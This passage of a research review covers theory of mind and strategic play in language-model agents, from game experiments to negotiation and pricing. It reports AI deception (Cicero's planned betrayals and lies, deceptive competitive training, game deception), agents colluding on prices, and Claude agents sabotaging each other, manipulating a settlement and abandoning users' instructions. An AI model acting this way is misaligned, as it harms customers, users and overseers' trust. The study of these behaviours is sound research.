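Another way to test understanding separately from winning is to have the model watch a game instead of playing, so that it can't succeed through a lucky habit of play. *Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025) presents a demonstration system in which a language model watches two programs play rock-paper-scissors. The model has to identify each program's strategy from a list of 19 possibilities, such as always playing rock or copying the last move.

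The model guesses the two programs' strategies, and the main score compares the chances of a win, draw or loss under that guess with the true chances. A wrong guess can still get a perfect score. If one program chooses rock, paper and scissors equally often, each result has a probability of one third whatever the other program does. The model could then mistake "always rock" for "always paper" and still predict the chances exactly. Wang and Liu therefore also measure how often the model names the right strategies. Even a model that names them all correctly might not play well, since models often fail to act on their own predictions.

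### Predicting a person's response to a particular move

In a negotiation, a player needs to predict how the other side would respond to each possible offer. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, reviewed 113 works on systems that model other agents, mostly to find out whether anyone had tested such predictions on people. In nine, the main experiment measured a real person's response to an action that the system or the experimenter had chosen. Only two of those also scored a proper forecast of the response, one in a tutoring game and one in a study of trust in robots. None of the 25 works on language models did so in any experiment.

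Recorded conversations can't easily replace such a test. Negotiators may make concessions when they already expect agreement. A model trained on their records would learn that concessions come before deals, but not whether a concession would help when no deal was expected.

Jiang and Wang propose a one-step test. At one turn in a negotiation, the system can either give up one item or repeat its offer with a justification. Three predictors first estimate the chance that the person will accept. One uses only the conversation so far, another uses only the proposed message, and the last uses both. The system then picks a message at random and sends it. The predictor that uses both should be more accurate than the other two, which would show that it had learned how this message works in this situation.

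Their count may miss relevant work, because they found the two qualifying studies only in a later, targeted search and one person classified most of the collection. They also don't claim that a successful system needs accurate forecasts. In the tutoring study, a model that predicted learners' responses more accurately led to a teaching policy that earned a lower reward.

### Whether adapting is enough

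Riemer and colleagues judge an agent's theory of mind by how well the agent adapts, and they give two reasons for not requiring it to represent beliefs. First, a model might predict a partner perfectly from some clue that always accompanies the partner's belief, and they see no practical difference between that and representing the belief itself. Second, learners without an explicit model of their surroundings can, in principle, represent the same behaviour as learners with one.

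Mirakhor takes the opposite position, that to cope with unfamiliar players, agents must reason explicitly about hidden beliefs and conventions. Xie, Zhao and Wilson accept better play as evidence of adaptation, but want accurate predictions in live play before calling it theory of mind.

If adaptation is enough, a model that has practised with a wide range of players should handle new ones, even if it can't describe their beliefs. If belief tracking is necessary, the model should fail against a new opponent whose beliefs lead to actions that can't be predicted from its past moves, and better estimates of those beliefs should fix the problem.

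Skill often fails against new opponents. The imitation-trained hider's loss to GPT-5.4 is one case. Riemer and colleagues found another in a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, which DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1. In rock-paper-scissors against a player that never changed its move, the model fell only 0.07 points a round short of perfect play, although it predicted just 64% of moves correctly. It would have done worse if it had acted on its predictions. Against a tit-for-tat-style opponent, it fell 0.91 points a round short, while a simple learner that kept a table of past results fell 0.22 short.

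But inaccurate predictions don't explain every failure. In the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, the same model predicted 89% of moves correctly but still scored 4.8 points a round less than the best policy, a gap about 19 times as large as the table-based learner's. It may have had the same problem as the GPT-4o agent that kept defecting against tit-for-tat.

The strongest case for adaptation comes from *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people in two games. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 faced programs that reasoned at three different depths. It adjusted to each of them and did better than the human players, which a fixed habit can't explain. But the researchers estimated the depth of GPT-5's reasoning by finding which formulas best fitted its choices, and a model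 that was good at spotting patterns might make similar choices without representing beliefs.

Their other game is harder to interpret as belief tracking. The model plays an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while a program decides whether to inspect. Asking the model to predict the program's choice before making its own raised the average payoff of all three models tested, but only GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance.

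| Model | Payoff without predicting | Payoff when predicting first | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No better than chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |

The groups of models and people that switched between working and shirking more often also earned more. The prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive and therefore harder for the program to predict.

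Mirakhor's own experiments with Hanabi also give some support to the view that adaptation is enough. The players were small neural networks that learned from recorded games and then from further play. The full method, BEACON, trains one player with a varied set of partners and uses models of the partners' beliefs to simulate how a game might continue. The table gives average scores out of 25.

| Method | With its usual partner | With a separately trained partner | With a partner trained on different records |
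|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, an older method | 23.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| BEACON without belief models | 24.2 | 23.8 | 21.8 |
| BEACON | 24.2 | 24.1 | 22.2 |

SAD's players scored well with familiar partners but failed almost completely with others, because they had learned conventions the others didn't share. BEACON largely solved this problem. Its belief models made training faster but raised scores with new partners by only about 0.3 points. Most of the robustness came from the rest of the method, which is built around practice with varied partners.

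ToM2Vec is better evidence that a successful model has modelled the other player. Training a model on a partner's reasoning improved its cooperation with GPT-5.4, a partner it hadn't trained with. But the training targets were a network's internal states, which may contain much besides beliefs.

None of these experiments compares models that play equally well against familiar opponents but differ in how accurately they track beliefs. Such a comparison would also need a game in which simple habits and belief tracking lead to different moves. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) tries to create one by adding a jester, who wants to be voted out. In ordinary Werewolf, a villager can do well by voting against whoever seems most suspicious. With a jester, the villager also has to work out whether that player seems suspicious despite trying to avoid the vote, as a werewolf would, or in order to attract it.

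## Experiments with human opponents and partners

Researchers could read the hide-and-seek programs' beliefs exactly, but they can't read people's beliefs that way. People also play differently depending on what they think they are facing. Some experiments put a person and a model in the same game. Others give a model a game that people have already played and compare its choices with theirs, which is cheaper but can't show how a person would react to the model.

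### Cicero among human Diplomacy players

In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and nothing binds them to what they agreed. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how Meta's Cicero joined a dialogue model with 2.7 billion weights to a separate planner. The dialogue model had learned from 12.9 million messages that people sent in 40,408 online games. During each negotiation, Cicero kept repeating the following steps:

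1. A model trained to imitate people predicted each player's orders from the board and the conversation.
2. The planner shifted those predictions towards orders that would benefit the player giving them.
3. Cicero chose its own orders as the best response to the adjusted predictions, with a small preference for what a person would do after the same conversation.
4. The dialogue model wrote a message to fit the orders Cicero planned for itself and the ones it hoped the recipient would give.
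5. Filters removed nonsense, messages that didn't fit the plan and messages likely to make the plan less valuable.

For fixed choices by the other players, the second step weighs human habit, $\tau$, against an order's value to the player giving it, $Q$, much as DipLLM's target policy does. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the prediction closer to habit:

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose Russia has promised a truce, and the imitation model gives an 80% chance that it will keep the promise. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to Russia than keeping the truce, the predicted chance of an attack is 22% with $\lambda = 1$, 40% with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 97% with $\lambda = 0.02$. Cicero relied less on a promise when breaking it would benefit the player who made it, without classifying messages as true or false.

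Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022 against 82 people, and Meta didn't tell them during the games that one player was a program. It scored 25.8% on average, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. Each negotiation lasted five minutes, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

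Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games and told the players that a program was taking part. People filled 69 of the seats and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. Cicero won 20 of the games, compared with about 14 expected if every seat had an equal chance of winning. The final supply centre counts show the difference in skill more clearly. Cicero averaged 7.9 as Austria and people averaged 1.0, although the averages for Italy were close, at 4.1 for Cicero and 3.9 for people.

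Cicero's conversation seems to have contributed little to its success. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let three players talk and kept four silent. The most useful form of communication gained a player only 0.2 supply centres more than sending random messages from old games, a difference that could be due to chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8. People might respond to talk more than Cicero does, but the games with people also suggest it was a weak persuader. The researchers had each person enter their planned orders before negotiating, to check whether suggestions changed them. Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, told the USC Information Sciences Institute that Cicero "knows what moves to make" but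 struggles to be convincing.

### Whether Cicero kept its word

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They trained the model that linked messages to orders on selected examples of truthful play, and Cicero's messages had to match the orders it planned for the current turn.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *AI Deception* after reading the game records. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England to defend it if anyone invaded there. Once England believed the promise, Cicero reported back to Germany. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal before making the promise. In another case, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

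These examples show that Cicero deceived people but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure the rate with a program that compares the orders a player promises with the orders it gives.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 0.76% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 1.5% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did. But only about half of the messages the program flagged were actually broken commitments, and it couldn't detect a false offer of alliance that named no particular move. Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from people. Their suspicions are poor evidence of lying, because they caught only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling one another.

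Players also lied more to Cicero. They marked 273 of their messages to it (about 5%) as deliberate lies, compared with 2% of their messages to people.

Cicero's design may explain how it could break promises despite efforts to make it honest. It recalculated its plan after every message, so it could drop a promise that no longer benefited it. Its messages about later turns were based on a model that imitated people, not on its own planner. It also filtered out messages that would weaken its position, such as a warning to a player it was about to attack. Matching each message to a current plan therefore didn't make Cicero a reliable ally, even if it deceived less often than the people it played.

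### GPT-4 with human partners

Cicero had trained extensively on Diplomacy. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 with prompts alone and no training on games. The two main games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If both choose football, the football fan earns 10 and the ballet fan 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get nothing.

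Going to football together and going to ballet together are both equilibria. There is also a random equilibrium, in which each player picks their own favourite with probability 10/17. These are the average payoffs per round for some ways of playing:

| Football fan | Ballet fan | Football fan's points | Ballet fan's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes turns | Takes turns | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Always football | Always gives in | 10 | 7 |
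| Always football | Alternates | 5 | 3.5 |
| Random equilibrium | Random equilibrium | 4.1 | 4.1 |

People often settle on taking turns. When GPT-4 took the role of the football fan and its partner was a program that alternated, it chose football every time, as in the third row. When asked, it correctly predicted the alternation from the fifth round onward, but it didn't adjust its own choices. When Akata and colleagues had it predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it took turns from round five.

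In the experiment with people, 195 participants played ten rounds of each game. The researchers told them they might face a person or a program, but everyone played GPT-4, either with or without a prompt to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. In the Battle of the Sexes, the prompt increased successful coordination and raised people's average scores (estimated effect 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15). In the prisoner's dilemma, it slightly increased mutual cooperation, but the estimated effect on people's scores was only 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.51). Participants were also more likely to think the prompted version was human.

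The ordinary version of GPT-4 had to answer with a single token, so the prompt may have helped partly by letting it reason at all. Current models that reason before answering might need the prompt less. Nobody played another person, so the results also don't show whether GPT-4 with the prompt is as good a partner as a human.

### People guessing against models

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) studied what people expect of a model. In groups of three, 72 students each chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the student closest to two thirds of the group's average won £3. In equilibrium, everyone chooses zero. The average can't exceed 100, so nobody should choose a number above 67. If everyone expects this, nobody should go above 44, and so on down to zero.

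Choosing zero can lose against real people, who rarely follow that reasoning to the end. In a three-player game, if the other two players choose 20 and 60, the average is 26.7 and the target is 17.8, so the player who chose 20 wins. With only two players, zero never loses, because the lower number is always closer to the target.

The students chose an average of 29 against other students and 23 when told that their opponents were ChatGPT and Claude. The share choosing zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six expected the models to reason their way to zero, and four expected them to cooperate by picking the same number and sharing the prize.

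Both expectations were wrong. When the researchers prompted GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 beforehand, both chose 50. The mistake did not put the students at a disadvantage, because any number below 50 wins against two players who choose 50. Practice may also explain part of the difference, since everyone played against people first. In three of the four sessions, students had done several similar tasks before they played against people, and the gap between the averages in those sessions was 4.1, small enough to be due to chance.

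### Models compared with recorded human play

*The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) used records of the two-player guessing game from 168 students and 130 experts in economics and psychology. The researchers prompted two Claude models in 12 ways each, some with invented biographies, and converted average guesses into levels of reasoning. A random player, at level 0, averages 50, and each further level multiplies the guess by two thirds, so the human average of 29 is about level 1.3.

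Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller model, came within 0.02 levels of the human average with its most elaborate prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never came closer than 0.95 levels, almost certainly because it guessed lower. A stronger model can therefore imitate people less well. But an average level describes the people poorly. The experts' average guess was 21.7, or about level 2, but 37.7% of them chose zero and the rest averaged about 35.

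#### Rock-paper-scissors

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave six models rock-paper-scissors games that people had played in earlier studies. A win with rock put a player twice as far ahead of the opponent as a win with paper or scissors, so the equilibrium strategy is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. People and models instead chose all three about equally often. Against an opponent who plays that way, always playing rock gains an average of a third of a point a round, while the equilibrium strategy only breaks even.

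The models and people also played 50-round matches against two programs that followed simple patterns. The first usually repeated a winning move, and after a loss it switched to the move that beats the one it had just played. The second usually repeated a losing move, and after a win it switched to the move that loses to the one it had just played. The table shows wins minus losses.

| Opponent | People | Average of six models | DeepSeek-R1 |
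|---|---|---|---|
| First program | +2.0 | +4.5 | +7.0 |
| Second program | +6.4 | −6.4 | −20.3 |

After losing, the models tended to switch to the move that their last one would have beaten, which could explain both of their results. For example, a model that loses with scissors to rock then switches to paper. The first program has just won, so it usually repeats rock and loses. The second usually switches to scissors and wins again, and it keeps winning if both sides keep to their habits. People adapted by repeating winning moves more often against the second program.

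DeepSeek-R1 did worst despite its extended reasoning, and it accounts for about half of the models' total deficit against the second program. Each model played each program only three times, so the individual scores are uncertain.

Newer models did better than those in Zheng and colleagues' study in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used records of 411 people playing rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs, in games of 300 rounds. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B to play the same programs 20 times each. The strongest models won more often than people and beat more complex opponents. The models also had more time to find a pattern than in Zheng and colleagues' 50-round games, so being newer may not be the only reason they did better.

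Wang and colleagues compared how people and models played by having a language model write and revise short programs that predicted each player's next choice. They favoured programs that were accurate and simple. The best programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both estimated the value of each move and tracked the opponent, but Gemini's tracked the opponent in more detail and also learned from what other moves would have earned. This is evidence of deeper strategic play by Gemini, although a program that predicts a player's choices doesn't necessarily work the way the player does.

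#### Cooperation and the length of the game

Zheng and colleagues also compared cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 65 if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 100 and the other earned 10. With these payoffs, a threat to defect forever after one defection can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 0.54.

| Chance of another round | People cooperating | Models cooperating |
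|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 38% |

People cooperated more as another round became more likely, but the models hardly changed. The models cooperated in a third of choices even when the chance of another round was zero, but in 16% when the prompt simply said that there would be one round, which is the same game. They seem to have responded more to the mention of a possible future round than to its probability. The averages combine very different models. When the prompt gave a probability, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in almost every choice and DeepSeek-R1 in almost none.

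Calibrated models can match people more closely on average. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that calibrated models reproduced group patterns of cooperation without being given invented personalities. A model can match a group's average without adapting to a particular person the way people adapted to the rock-paper-scissors programs.

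### Why self-play can fail with people

Training a model only with copies of itself doesn't reward it for learning how people play. This need not matter in a two-player zero-sum game, because no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy. But when players have to cooperate, several conventions may work equally well, and self-play can settle on one that people don't use.

Suppose a prize lies in one of two boxes. A speaker knows which box holds it and says "left" or "right", and a listener then opens a box. Both earn 1 if the listener finds the prize. A pair that uses the words literally always succeeds, but so does a pair that has learned to use "left" for right and "right" for left. Both codes are equilibria with the same reward, so nothing in self-play favours the literal one. If a speaker with the reversed code meets a person who takes the words literally, the person never finds the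 prize and would do better to ignore the speaker and guess.

Bakhtin and colleagues saw the same problem in Diplomacy without messages. A self-play program that was better than any human in a two-player version did poorly in games with several people, because it had learned to play in ways its potential allies didn't expect.

To remedy this, they penalized Cicero's planner during self-play for moving too far from human play. In the box game, if both players start with the human habit of using the words literally 95% of the time, a literal message succeeds 95% of the time and a reversed one 5%. The literal code therefore starts with an advantage, and the penalty discourages players from drifting from it later. Cicero's results with people are consistent with this remedy working, although its planning and its training on human messages also contributed.

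Another remedy is to train with varied partners. If half of the listeners take the words literally and half reverse them, a speaker that always uses the same code finds the prize half the time. A speaker that starts with the literal code and switches after a failure succeeds in 9.5 out of 10 rounds on average. Varied partners can therefore teach a player to work out which convention its partner is using.

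This approach worked for Mirakhor's Hanabi players, and Sarkar and colleagues' fixed crewmate served a similar purpose in Among Us. The partners in both cases were networks, and success with them doesn't guarantee success with people.

Ye and colleagues' Werewolf model, which learned from both human examples and varied partners, played against people and won 12 of 20 games. This is encouraging, but with so few games, the model's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

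## Risks when trained agents act for people or against them, and proposed safeguards

The people in these experiments played the games themselves, but in commerce a person or company can send an agent to negotiate, often with someone else's agent. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026). Such an agent's bad moves cost its user money, and its successful deceptions cost other people money.

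### Worse deals for people with weaker agents

Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay $70. Any price in between benefits both, so their agents are bargaining over how to divide $30. The agent that better estimates the other side's limit and reveals less about its own will get more of the $30.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agent then made deals without checking back with them. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Employees carried out the deals from one of the all-Opus runs.

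For the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. In one case, the same buyer and seller agreed on $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If each person were equally likely to prefer either, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

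Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to prices or sales. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which employees traded books, also found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Its agents lost more value because their estimates of users' preferences were inaccurate. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

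Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a smaller disadvantage. In simulated retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. Yale researchers have compared five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations, but the university's announcement, covered by Newsroom America in *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), doesn't name the models or the winner.

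Liang and Xu's results give reason to doubt that the more capable agent always wins. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product agreed on a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. Among one company's models, the more capable one got more. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. Between companies, capability predicted the split poorly. Against other companies' best models, Google's best model got 67% of the gains as buyer and 48% as seller, while Alibaba's best model got 27% as seller.

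More capable models agreed less often to contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest group did so in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the best group in none.

How much the prompt said each side would lose from delay influenced who gained more than the model or the company did, and explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. A company could therefore gain by making its agent more patient than the company really is. However, both agents in the experiment knew these losses, and a real opponent would have less reason to believe them. Liang and Xu report that prompting strategy also mattered in an MIT Sloan competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Asking for a tough style, as some of Anthropic's employees did, may simply be a weak instruction.

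Bargaining was also unequal long before these agents existed. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which experienced users captured more of the gains. An agent could narrow that gap for an inexperienced user as easily as widen it. Few consumers have let agents shop for them so far. Landymore reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) that agents placed only $20 million of orders through the payment company Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments over the same days in 2025.

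### High prices without an agreement

Sellers' agents can also cooperate with each other at their customers' expense. Suppose three sellers of the same product earn 12 a round in total, or 4 each, if all charge a high price. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny takes every customer and earns almost 12. If the others then cut their prices to cost, nobody earns anything after that.

If the game continues with probability $\delta$ after each round, keeping the price high is worth $4/(1-\delta)$ to each of the three. For $n$ sellers, it beats undercutting when

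$$\frac{12/n}{1-\delta} > 12, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta > 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

The threshold is two thirds for three sellers and seven eighths for eight. At $\delta = 0.9$, a seller who keeps the price high expects 40 with three sellers but only 15 with eight, so larger groups find it harder to sustain a high price. Sellers can do this without communicating, as long as each sees the others' prices and expects a cut to bring retaliation.

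In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple learning programs can learn by trial and error to keep prices high. Pairs of programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make over ordinary competitors. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that GPT-4 agents also charged more than the competitive price, and that small changes in the prompt's wording changed the size of the markup.

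Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude, but language models can start almost at once. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of three to eight Claude agents sold goods that cost them all the same, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anthropic points out that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, which can weaken competition.

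Matching prices don't prove collusion, because competitors selling identical goods at just above cost would also charge the same price. A forced price cut like Calvano's is a better test because it shows whether the other sellers punish the cut. Not all language models collude. The pricing model in *GameTalk* undercut its rival, although that rival was unusually easy to fool. In real markets, new competitors and differences in sellers' costs also make high prices harder to sustain.

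### Whether dishonesty spreads

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured how competitive training affects models' honesty when they sell products, campaign for election and post news on social media. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote pairs of messages, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people, chose between them. One version of each model learned to imitate the winning messages. Another also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages in a pair.

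GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, candidates and news stories. The table gives the percentage that it flagged as false or misleading.

| Model and training | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 0.91 | 5.70 | 1.66 |
| Qwen, winning messages | 1.43 | 6.97 | 3.97 |
| Qwen, winning messages and audience's thoughts | 1.27 | 7.23 | 4.79 |
| Llama, untrained | 2.28 | 5.08 | 7.78 |
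| Llama, winning messages | 2.41 | 6.41 | 6.64 |
| Llama, winning messages and audience's thoughts | 2.60 | 6.41 | 5.53 |

Dishonesty rose in every case except Llama's social media posts, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. However, the rates remained low. Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, the study's most striking figure, but this was an increase from 1.66% to 4.79%.

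Two of the headline comparisons also combine results from different models. El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain comes from the Llama model that learned only from winning messages, and that model's deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from the other Llama model. For elections, they pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

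Competition may not have caused the increase. Qwen's sales training barely helped it win customers, yet its misleading pitches rose from about nine to about fifteen out of 1,024. Training on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the rise comes from fine-tuning a model on its own writing.

These results concern dishonesty within the tasks that the models trained on. There is less evidence on whether it carries over to other situations. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games by rewarding wins. They then tested it on those games and three others, both as the hidden team and as the majority trying to find that team's members. The table compares its win rates after imitation alone with those after reward training.

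| Role and opponent | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden side, against its training opponent | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden side, against a new opponent | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Majority side, against its training opponent | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority side, against a new opponent | 40.8% | 57.2% |

The model's skill at finding hidden players carried over to a new opponent, but its skill at hiding did not. Like the bargaining model in *GameTalk*, it may have learned what one opponent would fall for. A model can still try to deceive after losing its skill at it, so these win rates don't measure how honest the model is.

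*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that deception learned in games has almost no use outside them. One of its examples is Solly, a program that plays the bidding game Liar's Poker and bluffs more than people do. Solly can bluff only by making bids, so it is no threat to anyone outside the game. The argument is weaker for language models, which lie in a game by writing the same kinds of sentences they write to users.

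Harmful behaviour that a language model learns in one setting may spread to others, though the evidence is indirect. El and Zou cite work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on a narrow set of unsafe examples and found that they behaved harmfully or deceptively in unrelated situations. But those models had imitated bad examples, whereas a model that learns to bluff in poker is following the rules.

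Deception is already common in models without game-specific training. In *Four Bridges* (2026), every frontier model tested deceived other players without being told to, at rates from 6% to 100%, with an average of 73%. The researchers speculate that reward-based training may encourage deception when it is advantageous. However, high rates in a game designed to make deception tempting don't show where the tendency came from.

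### Escalation between agents

Two sides can end up in a conflict that neither wants if each expects the other to attack. In a stag hunt, for example, each side might earn 4 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it earns 3 and the other gets nothing. A side that expects an attack with probability $p$ earns $4(1-p)$ on average by holding back and $3 - 2p$ by attacking, so attacking is better when $p$ is above one half. A side that mistakes a defensive move for a threat may therefore attack, which confirms the other side's fears.

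In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues put five language models in charge of imaginary countries in simulated international crises. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

Newer models still escalate conflicts in simulations. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models responded to threats more often by escalating than by complying, and none chose to give in.

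Such simulations may be weak evidence of what a model would do with real weapons. In them, a model launches a missile by picking an option from a list, and it may be imitating crises from fiction in its training data. Results from a few games between particular models also depend heavily on the scenario.

In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, the stakes were much lower, but the agents took real actions on computers. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

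Anthropic gave agents incompatible orders, which made conflict unavoidable, and ran 120 such conflicts with each model. Most of those between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours, while 98% of those between copies of Mythos 5 ended in a truce. More capable models weren't always less aggressive, since Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace. Although the conflicts were set up deliberately, Anthropic designed the test after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

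In several of the Mythos 5 conflicts, the agents agreed to a contest to find which language ran fastest. The agent using Rust looked for a test that the others would accept as neutral but that Rust would probably win. Its reasoning included a warning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other agents accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions. The Rust agent ended the conflict and tilted the settlement in its own favour by working out what the others would consider fair. A model that understands others better can use that skill to cooperate and manipulate at the same time, so developers can't easily train one ability without the other.

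### Safeguards

#### Training for reciprocity

Advantage Alignment, which Piche and colleagues tested, trains a model to reciprocate. This makes the model harder to exploit but could make collusion worse. Sellers that match each other's high prices and punish price cuts are also reciprocating, and the customers who pay those prices aren't players in the game. To prevent this, a developer would have to count customers' losses in the reward or train the model to compete on price.

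Reciprocity can also prolong a conflict that starts with a mistake, as it does between two tit-for-tat players. The Claude agents made this kind of mistake when they took each other's ordinary work for sabotage. An agent that reciprocates therefore needs some way to forgive or to check what the other side intended.

#### Testing against exploiters

Training an opponent to beat a model can reveal weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. Piche and colleagues found this when a much smaller model deceived GPT-OSS-120B about the rules. People can also find weaknesses quickly. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Wall Street Journal staff talked a shopkeeping agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. In an earlier trial, Anthropic employees persuaded a Claude shopkeeper to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial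 loss.

Anthropic has also measured gullibility in a controlled test. An agent chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. These scouts followed a script. A trained exploiter would be a harder test because it would change its lies once they stopped working.

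#### Reducing deception directly

*Four Bridges* used its game to test ways of making models more honest. One was steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes. Qwen3.6-27B deceived less the more strongly it was steered. The method came from work on whether models report honestly about themselves, so its success in a game is some evidence that it works more widely. A developer would still need to check that a steered agent can keep its user's secrets, such as the highest price the user would pay.

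#### Limits on what an agent can agree to

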